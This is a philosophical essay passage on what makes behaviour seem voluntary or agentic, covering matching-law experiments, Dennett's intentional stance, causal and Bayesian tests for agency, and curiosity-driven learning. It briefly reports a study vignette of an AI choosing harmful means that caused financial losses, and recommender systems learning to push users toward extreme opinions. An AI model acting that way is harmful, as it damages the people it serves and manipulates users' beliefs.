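Neuringer, Jensen and Piff (2007), in *Stochastic Matching and the Voluntary Nature of Choice*, tested this by showing people a dot that moved repeatedly in one of three directions on a computer screen. Each direction was a gamble, and the dot changed colour when it won. Wins became available at random for each direction and stayed available until the dot next moved that way, so a good strategy was to favour the best option but check the others occasionally. In one experiment, participants watched six of these "actors" each play six games with different chances of winning. They then rated from 0 to 100 how well each actor represented the voluntary choices of a real person.

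An algorithm generated every actor's choices. It used the generalised matching law, a formula that describes how animals and people often divide their choices between options that pay at different rates. With three options and no built-in preference, the probability of choosing option X is

P(X) = R_X^s / (R_X^s + R_Y^s + R_Z^s)

Each R is the number of rewards the actor has obtained from that option. The exponent s, called sensitivity, determines how strongly past rewards affect the next choice. The six actors differed only in s. A strict matcher has an s of 1 and chooses each option in proportion to the rewards obtained from it. An undermatcher has an s below 1 and spreads its choices more evenly, while an overmatcher has an s above 1 and favours the most rewarded option more strongly.

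Suppose an actor has won 50 times on X, 30 times on Y and 20 times on Z. The table gives the probabilities for its next choice and their entropy, which cannot exceed 1.58 bits with three options. The overmatcher's value of 2 is only an illustration.

| Actor | s | X | Y | Z | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermatcher | 0.4 | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.276 | 1.57 bits |
| Strict matcher | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.49 bits |
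| Overmatcher | 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 1.23 bits |

An overmatcher's preference also tends to reinforce itself, because the option it chooses most often keeps bringing it more rewards. In most games the overmatchers tended to fixate on one option, which made them easy to predict. The undermatchers stayed hard to predict even when one option was clearly better. The strict matcher was predictable when nearly all its rewards came from one option and unpredictable when they came equally from all three.

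Neuringer and colleagues report that people judged the strict matcher closest to voluntary choice in each of five experiments. In the first, participants knew that algorithms had made all the choices. In another, the experimenters told a different group that some actors were real people and asked which ones. The strict matcher came first both times, and actors ranked lower the further their s was from 1 in either direction. The undermatchers were the least predictable actors, but people did not judge their choices the most voluntary.

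The strict matcher also won slightly more often than the others overall, so participants might have preferred it for its success. To check this, the experimenters added an actor that was given the location of a reward on every choice and another that was given it on 70% of choices. Both won more often than the strict matcher, yet participants rated both lower, and they rated the fully informed one lowest. Participants' comments suggest that these actors' choices looked controlled in a way that did not fit a gambling game.

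Another control tested whether random generation mattered. A "patterned matcher" divided its choices in the same proportions as the strict matcher and won just as often, but in a fixed order. If its rewards from X, Y and Z had come in the ratio 5 to 2 to 1, it chose X five times, Y twice and Z once, and repeated the cycle until the ratio changed. Each choice has a surprisal of 0 bits for an observer who has noticed the pattern. The strict matcher's choices would average about 1.3 bits at the same ratio, even for an observer who knew the formula. Participants rated the strict matcher as more voluntary, so matching the rewards was not enough to explain its rating.

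The ranking changed when the rewards were hidden. In a control described by Neuringer and Jensen, participants who saw the dot's movements but not its wins judged the undermatchers most voluntary. Because they could not tell whether the choices were achieving anything, they seem to have relied on unpredictability alone. Findings on animacy, the impression that something is alive, are similar. A shape on a screen looks more alive if it changes speed or direction unexpectedly, and also if it seems to be pursuing or responding to something.

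### What the ratings measure

Every actor in these experiments was a program, so participants were wrong whenever they identified one as a human player. The actor that people found most voluntary consisted of a short formula, a tally of its wins and a source of random numbers. The experiments therefore show what makes people attribute voluntary choice, but they don't settle whether any of the programs chose voluntarily.

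Even as a measure of attribution, the rating combines how voluntary the choices seemed with how human they seemed. Participants judged how well the dot represented the voluntary choices of a human player, so they may have rated some actors lower for being unlike people. For example, an actor with perfect knowledge of which slot machine is about to pay surely plays it voluntarily, but no ordinary gambler wins every time. A compulsive gambler does play like a human, but many people would hesitate to call that voluntary.

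Neuringer and Jensen consider a related objection. If experimenters altered pictures of Santa Claus and asked people which looked most like him, the answers would probably agree very well, but nobody would conclude that Santa exists. They reply that the word "voluntary" refers to a real pattern of behaviour, not to something hidden behind it, and that their participants were recognising this pattern. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, they reject the idea that an act is voluntary because a special mental event came before it. They compare volition to the sun's movement across the sky, which people described accurately for thousands of years but explained wrongly.

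Neuringer (2014), in *Operant Variability and the Evolution of Volition*, argues that behaviour is voluntary when its context and past consequences control both what kind of thing the agent does and how predictably it does it. A beginner on the violin produces varied sounds without controlling the variety, while an expert can play a well-known piece faithfully or vary its loudness and timbre at will. Neither unpredictability without this control nor a response to reward is enough to make behaviour voluntary. Experimenters have made a single brain cell fire more often by giving it dopamine each time it fired, but Neuringer expects that most people would not call its firing voluntary.

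This answers the Santa Claus objection, but the strict matcher also appears to fit the definition, because it responds to its wins and its predictability changes with them. Neuringer could accept this and say that the program acts voluntarily to a small degree, since he and Jensen think that volition comes in degrees. Or he could add a requirement, such as the ability to develop new kinds of response. But the five experiments did not vary that ability, so their ratings could not support the stricter definition. The brain cell raises the same problem. If dopamine could also control how regularly the cell fired, the cell would seem to meet both conditions, yet its firing would look no more voluntary than before.

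The definition also has trouble with coercion. Neuringer notes that people do not ordinarily regard an act as voluntary if a threat of harm forces it. A cashier who hands over money at gunpoint is responding to consequences about as well as anyone could, and she might behave more predictably or less predictably if that improved her chances. Her behaviour could fit the definition, but her choice is not free in the ordinary sense. To explain the difference, we need to know what she wanted and what alternatives she had, and we may not be able to infer either from her pattern of responses.

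Davidson's and Anscombe's accounts refer to the agent's reasons, which Neuringer's leaves out. He and Jensen have some grounds for distrusting what people say about their reasons, because research suggests that people sometimes invent explanations afterwards. That makes reasons harder to study, but it doesn't show that acting for a reason is the same as having rewards control how much one's behavior varies.

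### When an AI system does something unexpected

Like the participants who could not see the rewards, people who use AI systems often see what a system does but not what its training rewarded, so they might also treat unpredictability as a sign of will. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, draw on developmental psychology to suggest that people attribute mental states especially to agents that act unpredictably. *Noosemia* (2025) similarly proposes that chatbot users often start to see an agent behind the words when a reply is unexpectedly coherent or inventive. This proposal is theoretical, and it is hard to find experiments that vary only an AI system's unpredictability and then measure whether people attribute intentions or free will to it.

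The closest evidence suggests that people may also interpret surprises from AI in the opposite way. In an experiment reported in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 people interpreted replies that did not fit the conversation. The replies supposedly came from a human for 30 of them and from an AI for the other 29. The AI group put a reply down to misunderstanding 455 times, compared with 177 times in the human group, and was less likely to call it ironic. People were thus more likely to see intention behind an odd reply if they thought a person had produced it. Some Go professionals similarly took move 37 for an error at first.

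People may be more willing to attribute foresight to an AI when its unexpected step serves a goal. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose harmful means on its own and caused financial losses. Participants rated the AI as better able than the user to foresee the outcome (67.9 versus 38.1 on average) and blamed it more. But they did not read a version in which the AI behaved predictably, so the result cannot show that surprise raised the ratings.

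Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, made such comparisons for signs of purpose rather than unpredictability. In each of five experiments, people watched short videos of two robots that did not look human, only one of which showed a particular cue. The cues were affecting the surroundings, reaching a goal by different means, acting efficiently, learning from experience and adjusting to the situation. Each cue made people attribute more of a self to the robot, as measured by questionnaires about qualities such as agency, experience and intelligence. A single cue also led them to see other qualities that the videos had not been designed to show. Reaching a goal by different means is the cue most like Neuringer's purposeful variability, but the other four also made people attribute more of a self to the robot.

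Some users themselves distinguish useful from useless unpredictability. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) asked 20 people what it means to feel able to predict an AI system, and one answered that AI should be "just unpredictable enough and in the right way". Another thought that current systems are fairly predictable because they are not "true AI", and expected future systems with conscious thought to be slightly unpredictable. These comments show that the association between unpredictability and conscious thought exists, but not how common it is or whether unpredictability causes anyone to believe that an AI has a will.

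Learning how a system works does not necessarily change how people talk about it. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports a study of a chatbot called Day, which 11 of 22 participants described as having its own agenda. The researchers then revealed the strategies they had programmed into it. All the participants revised their view of it, but they went on saying things like "Day wanted depth". People also say that a car doesn't want to start, so this wording is weak evidence that they still believed the chatbot had intentions.

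## A thermostat, a rock and a robot: does agency depend on the observer's description?

Talking about a machine as if it wanted things can be a good way to predict what it will do. If you open a window in January, you can predict that the boiler will come on by supposing that the thermostat will notice the cold and try to warm the room, even if you don't know how the thermostat works. If that is enough to make the thermostat an agent, then whether an AI system acted, or something merely happened in it, may depend on who is describing it.

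### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and what we know of a thing's physical make-up, as a cook does who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as its designers meant it to. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, though this fails if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do what serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. ("Intentional" here covers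 beliefs and desires in general, not only doing things on purpose.)

Dennett points out that the intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and also on thermostats and animals as simple as clams. Seen this way, a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed, and a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

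Dennett concludes that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively using the intentional stance has beliefs in the fullest sense of the word. He considers this objective because a strategy for predicting behaviour either works or, like astrology, fails. But he adds that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can detect beliefs.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses pictures made of 900 black or white dots to explain how something can be objective and yet visible only from one point of view. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars and a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and list the exceptions. For a random scatter, no shorter message exists. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Observers do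 not create the pattern, but a creature with different senses or interests might never notice it.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule about how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. Anyone could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess player could skip nearly all of that work by working out White's best move. That prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may damage it. Everything in the grid is visible, so nothing hidden can be what makes the chess player real.

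An observer who takes the intentional stance can still often be surprised. Dennett notes that in chess, the observer can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves. The experts in Seoul did not foresee move 37, but supposing that AlphaGo was trying to win was still the best way to make sense of the move.

Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour. He imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well in the long run, and each treats his own failed predictions as noise. But they disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, and even about whether she will take her own life. Davidson had compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperature different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates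 the difference, since Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions. He still argues that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but thinks it makes the intentional stance too easy to adopt. His "unity condition" lets us attribute beliefs and desires only if they unite behaviour that no simpler description covers. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers everything it does, so we don't need to say that it wants food. Another animal may find food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its movements have only one thing in common, which is that they tend to get it food, so we need the goal to describe them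 together. The thermostat is like the sea creature, because "when the temperature falls below 20 degrees, close the switch" covers everything it does. Bennett accepts that this makes agency a matter of degree, but he thinks that thermostats have none.

### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that there is no single scale of agency. They start from a common definition, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

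To apply the definition to a thermostat, we first have to draw its boundary, which could enclose only the sensor and the switch, or the boiler as well. (For a neural network, we have to decide whether the random number generator is inside.) We then have to say whether the switch closed because of the cold air, the mechanism inside the casing or the person who set the dial, and the answer depends on which causes we include in our model.

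We also have to decide what counts as a goal. A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. But we could also say that a thermostat stuck on one output has the goal of producing it, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically, because any behaviour is consistent with a goal that makes every outcome equally good. Finally, we have to decide what counts as adapting. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting them stays the same.

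Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, and they describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. The examples show that the definition leaves these choices open, but that doesn't mean every choice is equally good. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, yet someone deciding whether to cross the line has good reason to measure it relative to the track. Similarly, a behaviour is novel only relative to a record, but a mathematician who wants to publish a proof has good reason to compare it with the published literature.

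Some choices of boundary and goal for the thermostat are plainly bad. A boundary around half the casing and a nearby teapot would not help anyone predict anything. We can predict what will happen when somebody opens a window if we assume the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, but not if we assume its goal is to convince everyone that it is a thermostat. A goal that makes all outcomes equally good is consistent with any behaviour only because it predicts none. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but say it is unclear which principles are defensible. If that question is open, they have not shown that the choice is arbitrary. They could reply, correctly, that preferring descriptions that predict well is itself a choice, but anyone who wants to know what a system will do next has already made that choice.

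People who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts can still agree that it changes its output while following a fixed rule. They disagree only about what "adapt" means, and specifying the meaning settles the question. Predictive power does not settle it, because both answers fit everything the thermostat does.

### If its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a demanding test for agency. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe fails the test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

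Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

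and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned this over repeated trials will start going left. This shows that going left or right is a decision in the sense of the definition.

The experimenters can also find out the purpose of the mouse's decision. If they made the ice more slippery, so that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would learn to choose the opposite side. But if the cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, it would have no reason to adjust to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

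If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

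Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Once training ends and the program's policy is frozen, the program usually can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, though the training process could have adapted by producing a different policy. They infer that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

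Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition but treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider how a system generates actions, how well it represents the results of those actions and how it adapts when the results change. The thermostat reacts to the temperature but doesn't represent the results of its actions or adapt when they change. Some robotic grippers adjust their grasp after each success or failure, and can partly compensate if one finger becomes less responsive. Such a gripper passes Kenton and colleagues' test without help from its designers.

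A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its answers adapt to earlier parts of the conversation. If the model runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else, it adapts to the effects of its actions, at least until the task is over. Miehling and colleagues require a system to find its own means to a goal, but not to choose the goal.

The result of the causal test still depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. If a model includes all three, the blueprint counts as a decision and accuracy as its goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision, and if we leave out accuracy, it counts as the blueprint's goal.

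Abel and colleagues cite the dependence on variables as evidence for their view, but these three models do not contradict one another. In the model without a blueprint, the variable labelled "thermometer" stands for the whole process that produced the thermometer, including the designer's work, so the label "decision" does not mean that the thermometer itself decided anything. Kenton and colleagues also advise investigators to choose variables that matter to the question and that they know how to measure and change. This advice rules out many bad choices, though more than one good choice remains.

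Leaving out a causal link can hide what a system is doing. Recommendation systems may learn to push people towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. Some researchers had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicted instead of the user's actual clicks, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. If it was trained on people's past clicks, a change in how content affects opinions would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. By their test, the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even if none of its recommendations surprised anyone.

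### Comparing "agent" with "device"

The causal test requires an experiment, or enough knowledge of the system to work out what an experiment would show. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a method for an observer who can only watch. The observer compares the hypothesis that the system is a device, in which a rule connects inputs directly to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which has a goal and usually does what is best for reaching it. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds between the two, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the observed behaviour's probabilities under each hypothesis.

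Suppose we watch a robot make ten moves. The hypothesis that it is an agent heading for its charger gave each of these moves a probability of 0.9, and the device hypothesis gave each a probability of 0.5. Every move is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under the agent hypothesis, so after n moves

odds for agency = prior odds × 1.8ⁿ

After ten moves, the ratio is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 100 now has odds of about 3.6 to 1 in favour of agency. A more sceptical observer who began with 1 to 10,000 is now at about 1 to 28, and still thinks the robot is probably a device. They have seen the same moves, and neither has made a mistake. After twenty moves, the ratio is about 127,000, which gives the first observer odds of about 1,275 to 1 and the second about 13 to 1, so both now favour agency.

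Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered rules that used only the previous move and what was directly in front of the system. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. Both hypotheses allowed for mistakes, and the prior odds were even. The table converts their results into total surprisal in bits, where a lower figure means the hypothesis predicted the path better.

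| Path | Device | Agent | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Almost 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | About 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The roundabout route to a balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. A forecaster who gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have had a total surprisal of 200 bits, lower than under either hypothesis, so the odds of 12 to 1 mean only that "device" predicted the path less poorly than the alternative.

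On another path, the system headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The odds were about a trillion to 1 for a device if the agent hypothesis assumed a single goal throughout, but about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent if it allowed the goal to change. More evidence brought the two people watching the robot closer to agreement, because they used the same hypotheses and differed only in their prior odds. Observers who disagree about what an agent can be like may instead disagree more as they watch.

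The observer's conclusion also depends on which devices they consider possible. If they include every rule that a computer could follow, some of those rules will calculate what a goal-seeker would do. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as such a device makes the description only a limited amount longer. If the observer penalises hypotheses only for their length, the odds in favour of agency therefore have an upper limit.

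Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge". The device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", and in a normal house both predict the same behaviour. New observations therefore leave the odds unchanged, so two observers who start with different odds will never agree, however long they watch. An experiment that rewired the heater would break the tie. The device description predicts that the thermostat would keep switching the heater on in the cold, whereas an agent that had learned about the change would stop.

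Kenton and colleagues criticise the Bayesian method for considering only what a system actually does. It might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the rock does exactly what someone who wanted to block the pipe would do. The two methods also seem to give different results for the AlphaGo network that proposed moves. Orseau and colleagues say there is strong reason to take the intentional stance towards this network even without the search, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. But the trained network is frozen, so it would keep proposing the same moves if the rules of Go changed, and it would fail the causal test unless we included its training. "It wants to win" is still the better description for an opponent playing under the current rules, but it is a poor guide to what the network would do under new ones.

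### Evidence of agency, or agency itself?

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent. They describe this probability as a measure of how much sense it makes for a given observer to call the system an agent, so it does not express uncertainty about a hidden fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett's view, likewise denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. According to the essay, the only objective fact is how well the intentional stance models the system's behaviour from a given observer's point of view. Philosophers call this position interpretivism.

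In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) gives the realist answer. Agency is the first of his three conditions for free will, so he needs it to be more than a way of talking. He argues that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. But being explainable in this way is not what makes the system an agent.

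On this view, the evidence can mislead. Suppose a child steers a toy car by radio. The car avoids the furniture and chases the dog, so an observer can predict it well by taking the intentional stance, but the agent is the child. An interpretivist can reach the same conclusion by treating the child as part of the system, since an observer who does so can also predict that the car will stop at dinner time. The two positions differ more clearly about Ella. A realist can say that Brown or Jones is closer to the truth about her beliefs even if no prediction will ever show which, while Dennett denies that there has to be such a truth.

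Realists also have a reason to look inside a system, because internal states that work like beliefs or goals would be further evidence of agency. List cites research that found representations of space and time in language models. He adds that a complete description of a system's algorithm would not refute a description of it as an agent, just as a complete description of someone's neurons would not show that she never chose how to vote.

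Many people feel that this still misses something, because a machine's beliefs and goals get their meaning from an interpreter, not from the machine itself. In the same way, the 20 on a thermostat's dial stands for a temperature only because people marked the dial that way. According to Bennett, Dennett accepts that a machine's "desires" depend on what its owners want it for, but argues that animals are no different, because their purposes depend on what natural selection favoured.

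Bennett finds this unconvincing, since people attributed thoughts to animals for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution. In his view, what an animal believes and wants depends on how it behaves, and would behave, in a range of environments, however it came to be that way. If we judge machines by the same standard, the thermostat has no goal of its own, because we can describe everything it does without mentioning one. The robotic gripper is a harder case. It changes its force and movements in many ways, and these changes have a common purpose, which is to keep hold of the object. Engineers gave it that goal, but a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own, as when an employee takes on a task from a manager.

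None of this shows that the gripper understands what it is holding, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) do not require an agent to have such understanding. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they grade AI agents by their autonomy, their effect on the world, the complexity of their goals and the range of tasks they can do. They point out that a robot may navigate a room and do complicated things there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Such a robot is an agent in their sense, but it may not have the beliefs and attitudes that Davidson requires for acting for a reason.

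## Curious agents and the television that shows noise

Engineers can make a robot explore a room by having it predict what its camera will show next and rewarding it whenever it predicts badly. At every step, the program calculates the system's surprise as a number, based on the system's own predictions.

### A reward for prediction errors

Programs that learn by trial and error normally need a reward, such as the score in a video game. If the reward is rare, a program may never find it and so never learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, using the agents' own prediction errors as the only reward.

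At each step, a neural network condenses the current image into a list of numbers called features. A second network, the forward model, takes the current image and the action the agent has chosen, and predicts the features of the next image. The agent then acts, the next image arrives, and the program compares its features with the prediction. The reward is the surprisal of what arrived:

rₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

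Here xₜ is the current image, aₜ the action, and φ(xₜ₊₁) the features of the next image. In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. If the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, this matches the formula up to a constant and a change of scale.

Suppose the forward model predicts the features 3 and 1, and the next image has the features 3 and 4. The reward is (3 − 3)² + (4 − 1)² = 9. The program then adjusts the forward model to predict better and the agent's policy to make actions followed by large errors more likely. If the forward model predicts 3 and 3 next time, the reward falls to 1. The reward from a place therefore shrinks as the agent learns to predict it, and training pushes the agent towards places it cannot yet predict.

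With one type of feature, the curious agents scored higher than an agent playing at random in 75% of the Atari games, although they were never given the score. An agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In a few games, though, they did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity often works because designers build games to reward people for finding new things.

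### The maze with a remote control

Prediction errors do not always shrink with practice. Suppose a dot on a screen is black (0) or white (1) at random. The forward model's best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the dot gives the agent a reward of 0.25 at every step, forever. A screen full of such dots gives far more. Even with a perfect forward model, the average reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will seek out the most random events it can find. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A poor learning algorithm or missing information can also keep the error high, even if the screen is not truly random.

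Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in their games, so they built a maze of nine rooms to test for it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned 1 point. Agents that learned only from this point did not find the goal in any trial, whereas agents that also received the curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

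Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently. They present the results as learning curves and give no single figure for the delay, so the experiment is better evidence that the trap exists than of how strong it is.

One type of features came from a network that learned to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Such features tend to leave out anything the agent cannot affect, including a television that changes by itself. With the remote control, the agent's own action changed the picture, so the features no longer kept it from distracting the agent.

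The agent controlled whether the channel changed but not which picture appeared, much like the submarine captain who threw dice to choose a turn. If the television had frozen on one picture, the prediction errors would have shrunk and further training would have led the agent elsewhere, so pressing the button passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency while training continues. An action can therefore serve a system's goal even though its outcome is surprising by the system's own measure. In this case, the action served the goal because its outcome was unpredictable.

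### Rare events and changed beliefs

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure surprise by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis M, called the prior, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior after seeing the data D. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the two:

S = Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

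Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and we give each hypothesis a prior of 1/2. The probability of heads is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, so heads has a surprisal of 0.42 bits. After seeing heads, we should think the coin is fair with probability 1/3 and two-headed with probability 2/3. The change in belief is

1/3 × log₂(2/3) + 2/3 × log₂(4/3) = 0.08 bits

Tails has a probability of 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. It proves that the coin is fair, which raises the probability of that hypothesis from 1/2 to 1, a change of 1 bit.

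Now suppose a television shows one of 1,024 images at random, and the agent already knows that they are all equally likely.

| Observation | Probability | Surprisal | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/4 | 0.42 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Tails | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One image of known noise | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits |

Each image on the noisy television has a much higher surprisal than tails, but the agent learns nothing from it. Similarly, once tails has come up, every later toss of the coin has a surprisal of 1 bit but leaves our beliefs unchanged.

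Before the first toss, the expected surprisal is 3/4 × 0.42 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.81 bits, and the expected change in belief is 3/4 × 0.08 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.31 bits. The other 0.5 bits of surprisal is the randomness that would remain if we knew which coin we had. A curiosity reward based on surprisal includes both amounts, but the agent can learn only the 0.31 bits.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on human attention by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched video clips of street scenes, television and games. About 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average, as calculated with a simple model of colour, movement and other basic features. The figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at. The measure predicted gaze better than five alternatives, including local entropy. By the same measure, noise made of randomly coloured pixels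 soon stopped being surprising.

Bayesian surprise is zero for noise only if the agent has learned that it is noise. An agent that still suspects a pattern in the images will keep changing its beliefs about what the pattern is. The measure can also become too insensitive, because a single observation barely changes beliefs that rest on a lot of evidence. The 2026 journal version of *Mutual Information Surprise* gives the example of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for its class. Physicists relying on Bayesian surprise might have dismissed it as an anomaly, because one particle would barely have changed their beliefs about particle lifetimes in general.

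### Learning progress and random networks

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem was to reward an agent when its prediction errors shrink over time. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, suggested this in 1991. In its simplest form, the reward is the average error before a period of learning minus the average error after it. An agent whose average error in a corridor falls from 8 to 5 gets a reward of 3, but it gets no reward for watching the television if its error there stays at 10.

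The agent has to estimate these averages, and one batch of random images may happen to be easier to predict than the last, which looks like progress. Averaging over more images reduces this problem, but the agent then takes longer to notice real progress. An agent rewarded for learning progress also cannot distinguish noise from a pattern that is still too hard for it. Turing's program on the Manchester computer followed a fixed rule, but an agent that got no better at predicting the program's replies would get no reward for studying them, and would stop before it could find the rule.

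Burda, Edwards and two other colleagues proposed random network distillation later in 2018. The method uses a neural network with fixed random weights, which turns each image into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. A second network learns to produce the same list from the same image, and its error is the agent's reward. The error is usually large for images unlike any the agent has seen and small for familiar ones.

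The second network predicts the list for an image it has already been given, not a future image, and the same image always gives the same list. Once the agent has often enough seen all the pictures on a television that switches at random between 30 stills, it therefore stops getting rewards for watching, even though nobody can predict which picture will come next. The method thus detects novelty rather than surprise. It would give little reward for the unexpected sight of the brother in the kitchen, since both he and the kitchen are familiar.

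Real static is harder to handle because even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white dots can show 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰, so practically every image is new. The second network isn't guaranteed to learn to handle static in general, and the agent can keep earning rewards until it does. Counting how often the agent has been in each situation has the same problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that counting reliably kept agents away from noisy televisions in simple grid worlds but isn't feasible in many environments with large numbers of unique situations.

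### Surprise over a run of observations

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, propose judging a run of observations together. Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one thing tells us about another. Between the type of coin and the result of the first toss, for example, it is the 0.31 bits calculated above. Wang and colleagues apply it to a system that chooses an input x, such as the temperature of a chemical reaction, and observes an output y:

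I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

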